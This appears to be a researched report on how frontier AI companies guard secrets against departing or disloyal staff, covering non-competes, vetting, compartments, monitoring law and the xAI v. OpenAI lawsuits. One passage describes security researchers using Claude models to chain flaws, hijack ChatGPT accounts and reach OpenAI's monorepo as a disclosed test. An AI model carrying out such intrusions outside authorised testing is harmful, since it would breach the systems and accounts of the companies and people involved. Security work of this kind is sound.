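| 12 months | Longest reported at Google DeepMind | 25% |
| 24 months | Legal maximum in China | 6% |
| 48 months | Maximum for well-paid staff in Florida | 0.4% |

If methods leak quickly, a short wait before an employee joins a rival provides most of the protection. Even three months of garden leave may be longer than necessary for algorithmic advantages that last only weeks. Tacit skill lasts longer. An engineer who can read a loss curve will still be able to read one after a year away, so a non-compete only delays the benefit to a rival.

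### What the studies found

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, gave the best-known argument against non-competes in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both were strong in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead. Earlier work had credited its more open business culture, but Gilson argued that this culture depended on law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, while an engineer in California could immediately take tacit knowledge to a competitor or a start-up. Each company would have liked to stop its own staff from leaving while hiring everyone else's. Because no company in Silicon Valley could stop its staff from leaving, knowledge spread and the whole district gained.

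Gilson compared two places that differed in many other ways, so his history can't isolate the effect of the law. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of the argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, using monthly employment surveys. College-educated men in California's computer industry, both in Silicon Valley and in other parts of the state, changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. That fits an explanation based on state law. But in other industries, Californians changed employers no more often than anyone else, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

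Michigan provided a better test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to follow inventors before and after the repeal, counting a move when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. After adjusting for the car industry's troubles, they found that moves by Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to states that still refused to enforce non-competes. The drop was steeper for people with skills specific to one company and for specialists in a narrow technical field, which describes many AI researchers.

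The 8% effect is modest, and the method misses anyone who changed jobs and never patented again. In a follow-up, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that Michigan's inventors, especially the most cited, also became more likely to leave for states where employers could not enforce non-competes. Britain could lose AI researchers to California in the same way.

Later studies point the same way. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) estimated that Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes for technology workers raised job mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. It found that when a state made non-competes easier to enforce by a typical amount, inventors there produced 16–19% fewer citation-weighted patents over the next ten years. Established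 companies did invest more, as defenders of non-competes predict, but the loss from slower spread of knowledge was much larger.

Patents are a poor measure of progress in frontier AI, where companies mostly keep their methods secret. Only a few companies have enough chips to train the largest models, so an engineer's freedom to found a start-up may matter less than it did in the early computer industry. The results also cover whole states, and one company can gain from restricting where its own staff can work next even if the region loses. This is why the British founders' letter called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem".

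### Background checks and clearances

A company that can't stop people leaving has more reason to screen the people it hires carefully. A standard commercial background check covers little more than criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities*, the agenda that security researchers published in July 2026. Such a check would reveal a false degree, but not a relationship with a foreign intelligence officer or a debt that makes someone open to bribery.

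The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up staff screening over fears of Chinese espionage. A year later, it reported that OpenAI had also introduced "enhanced vetting", according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025 had sped up the changes. OpenAI hasn't published what the vetting involves.

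US government security clearances require much deeper checks. Investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may use a polygraph. Lying on the forms can be a crime. *AI Security Priorities* proposes adapting this system for people who handle model weights, sensitive code or new algorithms, either by extending clearances to AI researchers or by borrowing selected parts, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Either way, companies would repeat the checks periodically and match each person's access to the results.

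The agenda argues that AI companies now face the same adversaries as defence contractors but have much weaker screening. It cites North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs in America. It also says that AI companies need staff with security clearances before the government can share classified warnings about threats to them. The experts ranked enhanced checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put them among their ten most important priorities.

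Its other example is Linwei Ding, whom it describes as having stolen Google's secrets for China's benefit, though a judge has since thrown out his espionage convictions. Ding's case is also weak support for vetting people when they are hired, because Google hired him three years before his first known upload. Repeated checks on travel and outside jobs would have had a better chance of catching him, if he had answered honestly or someone had verified his answers.

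Private employers can't use all of the government's vetting methods. American disability law generally forbids them to ask about medical conditions before making a job offer, and federal law bars most of them from using polygraphs on applicants. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends that governments give companies clearer legal authority, but it notes that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off talented people.

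Screening for something rare also produces many false alarms. In 2003 the US National Academies gave the example of 10,000 employees, including ten spies. A fairly accurate polygraph, set to catch eight of the ten, would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. At that rate, a company that rejected everyone who failed would turn away about 200 honest people for every spy. A fuller investigation can clear some of the honest people, but it costs more and takes longer.

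### Foreign staff, export rules and discrimination law

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in an American office counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and some deemed exports require a licence. An employer sponsoring an engineer for any of several common work visas must state on the petition whether it needs a licence.

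Export controls matter less to AI companies than they may appear to, because they cover listed technologies and exempt published information. Most training methods are not listed. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Military work is more likely to restrict who may take part.

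Discrimination law limits how far an employer can go beyond what export law requires. The table shows how the two usually combine for someone applying for a job at an American AI company.

| Applicant | Might need an export licence? | May the company reject them over citizenship status? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen born abroad | No | No |
| Permanent resident | No | Generally no |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | No |
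| Holder of a temporary work visa | Yes, depending on the technology and country | Often yes, but not over national origin |

A company may therefore decline to sponsor any visas, but it breaks the law if it sponsors Canadians and turns away equally qualified people because they come from China. It may require citizenship only where a law, regulation or government contract does. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Department of Justice found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export checks. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that it had cited export rules to refuse to hire refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025. British law is stricter as written because it treats nationality as part of race, though it allows exceptions for national security.

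The US government grants formal security clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. If AI companies required a clearance for all research on frontier models, they would have to remove many of the people now doing it. The agenda's alternative, selected checks, would avoid that.

### What would broad exclusion cost?

Much of America's AI talent was born abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A company of 1,000 researchers with the same mix would have 380 who took their first degree in China. If the company had two would-be thieves, both in that group, excluding the group would keep out 378 honest researchers along with them. Some of those researchers would take their skills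 to Chinese competitors.

This has happened before. In 1950 American officials withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech whom they suspected of communist ties. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile programme.

Milder signals can also drive people away. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China were about 40% of the reason. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In it, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The Department of Justice had recently ended a campaign of prosecutions over links to China. The 61% figure overstates how many scientists leave,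 because many who consider leaving stay.

Defenders of nationality screening can reply that states do pressure their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home, and that the damage from one stolen model could exceed the value of many researchers. These are better reasons to ask about specific ties and check the answers than to screen by passport. Klaus Fuchs, who spied at Los Alamos, was born in Germany, but two other spies there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York. A check for loyalty to a foreign state would not have flagged Levandowski, who was moving to an American company.

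### Taking on a rival's engineer

A company that hires from a competitor risks a lawsuit if it has reason to know that the recruit is using the competitor's secrets. Employment lawyers therefore advise precautions from the first interview. Interviewers should ask about a candidate's skills and published work, but not how the current employer trains its models. The offer letter should tell the candidate to bring no files, and to return any of the employer's material on personal devices and accounts or hand it over for deletion. On arrival, the recruit signs a statement confirming that they have done so, and the company tells managers which subjects they must not ask about.

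Some companies also put a recruit on a different problem for the first few months. An engineer who chose the training data for one company's model might begin by making another company's models cheaper to run. The existing team keeps dated records of its own experiments so that it can later show it found a method independently. This precaution delays the work the company probably hired the engineer to do. It also works poorly for negative know-how. If the recruit frowns when someone proposes an experiment, the new colleagues may learn that it failed elsewhere.

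Checking a recruit's files can backfire if the company ignores the result. Before completing its purchase of Levandowski's start-up in 2016, Uber had a forensic firm examine what he had kept from his time at Google. The firm found Google files, but Uber went ahead anyway. When Google's sister company Waymo later sued Uber, a court ordered Uber to hand over the firm's report.

The surest precaution when hiring from another company is to license its technology. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from the start-up Contextual AI, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela, and to pay the start-up roughly $100 million in a deal that included a licence to its technology. A suitable licence lets the recruits keep using the start-up's methods at DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic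 would be very unlikely to sell DeepMind such a licence, so engineers who come from them cannot bring their former employer's secrets with them.

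## How do AI companies restrict and monitor their own staff?

Frontier AI companies restrict sensitive projects to named staff and employ investigators who search computer records for signs of theft, such as copied files. These measures can limit what an engineer takes to a rival, even when the company cannot stop the engineer from joining it. The companies publish little about either practice, so most public knowledge comes from interviews, unnamed sources and one recent criminal case.

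### Compartments at OpenAI

Compartmentalisation limits each project's information to named staff. OpenAI's version is called "information tenting", according to a July 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed people close to the company. Staff can see a project's code and data only after OpenAI has "read them in" to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The team developing OpenAI's reasoning model o1 could discuss the work only with colleagues who had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the rule kept even senior staff out of one another's projects.

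OpenAI also tightened security in its buildings and on its networks. Staff scan their fingerprints to enter sensitive labs. Some systems are air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, so a thief has to reach the machine itself. Others follow a "deny-by-default" rule and block every outgoing connection that nobody has approved. Most office networks allow any connection that isn't on a list of known dangers. OpenAI's rule prevents an engineer, or a hacker who has broken in, from sending files to a personal account on an unapproved service.

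Compartments work by reducing the number of people who could leak a secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That comes to about 5% for 50 people, 63% for 1,000 and 99.8% for 6,000. In practice leakers aren't independent, because one resentful team may contain several, but the risk still depends heavily on the number of people.

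OpenAI's compartments have had gaps. In November 2026, five people familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026)). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. The company replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of the models. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI compartmentalizes its main research projects and leaves everyday code open to staff.

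Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a monorepo makes it easier to work across a codebase but doesn't isolate projects from one another. Plumb describes how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its monorepo in less than 72 hours. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help combine two security flaws and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee's Codex account then let them into the monorepo. They proposed one harmless change to show they had got in, and stopped without reading the source code.

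The size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have protected it, because a thief could spend weeks looking for anything valuable, but AI agents can now do that searching. OpenAI has begun to respond. One of AsiaOne's sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

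Dario Amodei described a similar system at Anthropic in Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Anthropic's most sensitive methods were what he called compute multipliers, changes to a model's design that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra computing power. The company told each one only to the people who needed it, so very few people could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. He said that if everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he could guarantee that they included a leaker and a spy.

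Amodei told Patel that even with compartments, a state would succeed in stealing the model weights if it made this its top priority. Anthropic aimed to make stealing a model cost more than training one, but had not yet achieved this. He also said that companies can compete openly to do the best safety research but have to do much of their security work quietly, which is one reason they say so little about it.

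The documents companies do publish are mostly about model weights. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted a similar two-person rule, allowed only approved software on staff computers, and begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that store its weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends stronger protection of weights as models become more dangerous, using RAND's scale of security levels.

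Limiting how fast data can be copied protects model weights much more than it protects code. At one megabyte per second, someone would need four days to copy the 350 gigabytes of BLOOM's weights, which gives security staff time to notice, but only seconds to copy a company's training code.

Anthropic's 2025 standard was meant to stop ordinary employees from stealing model weights, but it excluded "sophisticated insiders", who already had lasting access to the systems that process weights or could request it. These people also tend to know the most about how the company trains its models.

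### How insider-risk teams work

Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access leaks, steals or damages what the company protects. OpenAI has an insider risk team to keep model weights and other proprietary information from getting out. In 2025 the company dismissed some of the team's members and said it had to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI hasn't published the team's methods, but such teams work similarly across industries.

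AI companies start from access logs, which record who opened which file, when and on which machine, and whether that person then copied, printed or uploaded it. Door readers record badge swipes. Monitoring software compares each day's activity with what the same person, or others in the same job, usually does. An engineer who normally opens 20 files a day but downloads 2,000 on a Sunday night will trigger an alert. Someone who suddenly reads another team's documents or copies files shortly before resigning may also trigger one.

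A company can prevent some copying with device controls, such as disabling USB ports, blocking personal email and cloud storage on work laptops, and locking laptops remotely. Investigators look into copying that these controls don't block. They read the logs around an alert, ask the employee's manager whether there is an innocent reason, and involve lawyers before they confront anyone.

Leak investigations begin after information has become public. Investigators traditionally list everyone who had the information and look for the person who talked to a journalist. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. Another method is to give each person a slightly different copy. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once found a leaker by sending out emails that looked identical but had either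 one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap doubles the number of possible versions, so 13 gaps allow 8,192 versions, enough to give each of 6,000 employees a different one. A leaker who retypes or paraphrases the email defeats this method.

### The ChatGPT leak search

OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. In February 2026 The Information reported that when a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, its security team gives the text to this version, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

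The account comes from one person, whom The Information did not name, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way. The method is plausible, though, because OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that answers staff questions using Slack messages and Google Docs. The Decoder suggests that the leak search could use the same design. There would be plenty of Slack messages to search. Former staff told Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, that when OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, all of them used Slack constantly to discuss their work.

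Such a search is good at finding where a fact was written down, but it is much weaker evidence of who leaked it. If 40 people could read the Slack channel, any of them could be the source, as could anyone they told. The search may also point to the wrong document if several contain the same fact. If the leaker used a personal phone to message the journalist, the message won't be on OpenAI's systems.

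The search tool also creates a security risk. It needs access to documents from every compartment to find the source of any leak, so a thief who took control of it could search them all.

### Few leakers, many false alarms

Leakers, like spies, are rare, so monitoring software has the same problem with false alarms as a polygraph. Suppose 6 of a company's 6,000 staff are leaking secrets, and its monitoring software flags 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will catch about 5 of the leakers but also flag about 60 people who aren't leaking, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct.

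The table shows two ways to improve on this, with the same error rates.

| Whom the company flags | Leakers flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails one test, out of 6,000 staff with 6 leakers | 5.4 | 59.9 | 8% |
| Only those who also fail a second, unrelated test | 4.9 | 0.6 | 89% |
| Anyone who fails one test, out of 50 people cleared for a leaked project, one of whom leaked it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 65% |

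The second row is optimistic because two tests are seldom independent. For example, an engineer whose job is to move large datasets between data centres will set off both the alert for large transfers and the alert for unusual destinations. The third row shows that compartments also help after a leak, because investigators have far fewer innocent people to suspect when only 50 people knew the secret.

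Checking people every day produces more false alarms. Suppose the software raises an alert whenever someone's downloads are more than three standard deviations above their own average. If downloads followed a bell curve, each person would trigger an alert by chance on about one working day in 740, which is about eight alerts a day across 6,000 staff. Real downloads have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so there would probably be many more. Investigators who get too many alerts start to skim them. This is one way a company can miss a theft recorded in its own logs, as Google did for 19 months with Linwei Ding's uploads.

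Monitoring is still useful. A flag can justify quietly checking the logs, which does no harm to an innocent employee, but it is poor grounds for an accusation.

### Why logs miss what people remember

When an engineer uploads a file, software can log each step as the computer reads the file, opens a connection and sends the data, but it can't log the engineer remembering a method. The log may show that the engineer opened the document describing the method, but the entry looks the same whether the engineer was doing their current job or preparing for a new one.

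File logs also miss speech, which is at issue in the prosecution of an OpenAI engineer. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, behind the television in an executive conference room. Nine days later the FBI arrested the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

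Investigators built the case from other records, including camera footage. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he had also used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI said its models had helped it understand the device and work out where it came from.

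According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, Alfozan also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the allegations are true, he used the tool to help choose his targets, and investigators traced him partly through its records. The case has not gone to trial. A judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, and on 25 November prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

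Without using a recorder, someone allowed to attend those meetings could have remembered the main points and repeated them elsewhere, and no camera would have shown anything odd.

Compartmentalizing information is the only measure described here that limits what employees know, because an engineer can't pass on a method they never learned. It protects specific secrets but doesn't work for skill, and if a company hides most of its training runs from its own engineers, fewer of them will learn to interpret a loss curve.

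### Productivity tracking and recording staff to train AI

Monitoring software can also serve purposes unrelated to secrecy. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had told the tutors who help train its chatbot, Grok, to install Hubstaff on their computers. The program can record which websites and applications people use during working hours. xAI told the tutors that it would give the company a clearer view of their daily work and help it direct resources. Several objected to having Hubstaff on their personal computers, and xAI later let those waiting for a work laptop delay installing it.

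Meta has recorded staff for a third reason, to train AI. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks. Meta said that agents that use computers need examples of how people use them, and that it would not use the data "for any other purpose". More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that the company would grant every request.

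Within weeks, sensitive data from the programme's recordings became visible across the whole company, and Meta then paused the programme in June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

Meta's programme made its secrets harder to protect. A record of everything an engineer types can include passwords, unpublished code and messages about failed experiments. It also shows the order in which an expert tries things, part of the know-how that normally stays in people's heads. Anyone who copied such recordings of a research team might learn more about how the team works than they would from its finished code.

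### What employers may lawfully monitor

California lets employers monitor work accounts and devices fairly freely if they tell staff. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a state appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not confidential, because she sent them from a work computer after the company warned that it might read them. Since 2023 the state's consumer privacy law has also covered employees of larger businesses. These companies must tell staff what data they collect and why, and may not use it for incompatible purposes. Staff can ask to see their data.

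The state is stricter about conversations. Everyone in a confidential conversation must consent before anyone records it, so an AI company that bugged its meeting rooms to find a leaker could be committing a crime. Employers also may not film staff in toilets or changing rooms, and they generally may not demand employees' passwords to personal social media accounts.

In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, employers must do more than tell staff they are being monitored. They need a lawful reason, must choose the least intrusive method that works, and must assess the effect on staff before starting any monitoring likely to put their rights at high risk. The data-protection regulator accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime. The law gives extra protection to fingerprints and face scans. In 2024 the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop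 using them to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because it could have used cards instead. An AI company has a better argument for putting a fingerprint reader on the door of a room that holds model weights, because people can lend each other cards, as Ding did at Google.

The EU's rules are similar, because British data-protection law grew out of them. Regulators rarely accept employees' consent as the legal basis for monitoring, since few people feel free to refuse their employer. In December 2024 France's regulator fined a property company €40,000 for software that counted pauses in typing and mouse movement as idle time and took regular screenshots. Member states can add further rules. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before installing technology that can monitor staff. Since February 2025 the EU has also banned AI systems that infer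 workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The leading European case on private messages at work is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A company had dismissed an engineer after recording his chats on a work account, including some with his fiancée. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. Those courts should have asked whether the company had warned him in advance, how much it read, and whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The convention that the European court applies also binds Britain.

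OpenAI could therefore defend its reported leak search more easily in California than in London or Dublin. In Europe, it would probably have to show why it needed to search everyone's messages, not just those of people who had opened the leaked document.

### Do the benefits justify the costs?

Monitoring does catch some thefts. Google detected Samaneh Ghandali's alleged transfers, TSMC discovered the irregularities that led to its engineers' convictions, and OpenAI identified a suspect within days of finding the recorder. But nobody knows how many thefts monitoring misses, especially when someone takes one good idea rather than many files.

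The best evidence on how monitoring affects workers comes from outside AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined the results of 94 samples, with more than 23,000 workers, and found no sign that monitoring improved performance and a small increase in stress. However, most of these studies concern productivity tracking. An engineer may mind a log of file transfers much less than software that counts keystrokes, especially if the company explains the log.

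Compartments hinder work more directly. OpenAI's 2025 changes made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE. One person said that staff at first "either had everything or nothing", though the company later got better at giving people only the parts they needed. City AM noted that fewer people can improve a model when fewer can see it. It also noted that the security drive came amid concern about xenophobia in the technology industry. Confidentiality rules also apply to safety researchers. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three of them over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

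Staff can work much more slowly when they don't know what their work is for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled working at Los Alamos with a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, nine times the rate. They had also reorganised the work, and Feynman may have exaggerated, so the ratio is no guide to what an AI company would lose. But the reorganisation was partly the soldiers' own idea, and they had it once they knew why the work was urgent. Openness at Los Alamos also made spying easier. Scientists there could discuss the whole project with one another, and Klaus Fuchs learned enough to describe the bomb to the Soviet Union.

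A rough calculation suggests that compartments can preserve more of a company's lead than they lose, even if they slow research noticeably. Suppose they slow it by 5%, which would put the company about 18 days behind after a year. At the rate of progress Amodei gave in 2025, a secret method that halves training costs gives a company about six months' lead. Compartments would then make up for the delay if they prevented one such leak every ten years. Most methods give a much smaller lead, and rivals often discover them independently within months, so a company might have to prevent several leaks a year. No AI company has published an estimate of how much its compartments slow it down.

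The companies' choices suggest that many managers have put speed ahead of security. Some OpenAI staff who raised security concerns concluded that its leaders cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. OpenAI disputes this and says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It has reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, a large commitment that suggests its priorities have changed.

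## What have the trade-secret lawsuits established?

When monitoring shows that an engineer copied files before leaving for a competitor, the old employer can sue both the engineer and the competitor. The case against the engineer can be based on the copying, but the case against the competitor is much harder because the old employer must show that the competitor encouraged the copying or did something with the files. No court appears to have found that a frontier AI company trained a model with another company's stolen secrets. The lawsuit that came closest to this question ended before anyone examined how the accused company trains its models.

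### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025 eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI. On 24 September xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, accusing it of poaching the staff to get source code and other secrets behind xAI's chatbot, Grok. OpenAI was the only defendant, though xAI had already sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li.

The most serious allegations concerned Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture. xAI alleged that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that Fraiture copied code to his own device with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. Both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to xAI, OpenAI was unsatisfied with an interview presentation Li gave in July, kept him waiting for more than a week, and offered him a job only after he had taken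 the code.

OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) gave innocent explanations for most of this. The recruiter had sent Li a link to cloud storage the day before he uploaded the code, but OpenAI said the link led to paperwork on pay and benefits. xAI itself alleged that the code went to Li's own account. OpenAI denied that the July presentation ever took place. According to xAI, Fraiture had deleted the files before he started at OpenAI on 2 September. OpenAI also argued that its large pay offers were no sign of bribery, since xAI had offered both men millions of dollars to stay. It would be hard to tell a payment for stolen secrets from a salary when companies pay researchers this much.

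The evidence about the other six was thinner. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), two had kept work chats on their own devices and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party. One tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. Two weren't accused of taking anything. xAI also complained about a finance executive who had moved to a data-centre job at OpenAI, and said he considered xAI's data-centre operations its "secret sauce". OpenAI replied that he had used the phrase for the data-centre team, and a team of people is not a trade secret.

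Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case on 24 February 2026 but gave the company until 17 March to revise its complaint. At this stage of a lawsuit, the plaintiff doesn't need proof. The judge assumes that its factual claims are true and decides whether they make a legal wrong plausible, not merely possible.

Lin wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". Li and Fraiture had copied source code, but xAI had no facts suggesting that OpenAI told or encouraged them to, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). OpenAI was not responsible as their employer either, because neither man worked there when he took the files, and xAI did not allege that anyone used them at OpenAI afterwards. Lin held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. She reasoned that otherwise a company would risk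 liability whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job.

xAI's lawyers had urged her to consider the "whole gestalt" of the allegations, according to the case history in Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Lin found that the allegations fell short even when taken together. A cluster of departures is weak evidence of a plot, because it is also what happens when a company recruits heavily from a rival whose staff want to leave.

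The lawyers also argued that any evidence of encouragement would be in OpenAI's own records, which they could see only in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This is a difficulty for plaintiffs, since a recruiter who wanted stolen code is unlikely to ask for it in public. But if a suspicious departure were enough to start discovery, a company could use resignations to inspect its rival's files. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin refused xAI a six-month pause to gather evidence in March and said it should have investigated before it sued.

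xAI's revised complaint concentrated on Li. Konduparty (2026) reports that xAI accused him of disclosing secrets during recruitment discussions, and claimed that OpenAI was interested in how xAI had developed Grok and in advanced training techniques. This came closer to a claim about know-how, because Li could have disclosed a method by describing it, without handing over any file.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed trade secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any. At most,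 xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information.

Lin also rejected the idea that OpenAI's questions to Li amounted to encouraging theft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her as saying that asking about past projects and working out where a candidate would fit best are "routine" parts of hiring. She said treating them as misconduct could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

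The ruling gives interviewers considerable freedom. When an interviewer asks an engineer about the hardest training problem they have solved, almost any useful answer will convey some know-how. An engineer who reveals a secret in reply may be breaching a duty to their employer, but an interviewer who doesn't know this faces much less legal risk. Asking directly how a rival trains its models is still risky, because a specific enough question could suggest that the interviewer wanted the secret.

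Lin found only that xAI's allegations did not plausibly show that OpenAI had broken the law. She did not rule out that OpenAI had received xAI's secrets, and her orders don't bind other judges.

xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July. The same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, saying the case "should never have been filed", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Federal law allows this if a plaintiff brings a trade-secret claim in bad faith. But losing is not enough. In a 2019 case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed an award of fees because the other side had not shown an improper motive.

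xAI filed its opening brief with the Ninth Circuit in August. It argued that Lin had set an impossibly high bar and wrongly discounted supporting allegations from its former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The appeal appears to be still pending. If xAI wins, it could get the discovery it wanted, but it would still have to prove its case.

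### The separate case against Li

xAI's suit against Li, filed in August 2025, rests on much firmer evidence. xAI alleges that he took the code after accepting OpenAI's offer and selling about $7 million of his xAI shares, and that he later admitted the theft to the company. He has not admitted it in court. The FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and told him that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Li therefore invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, in response to many of xAI's questions. Lin ruled that he had to attend a deposition but could refuse individual questions.

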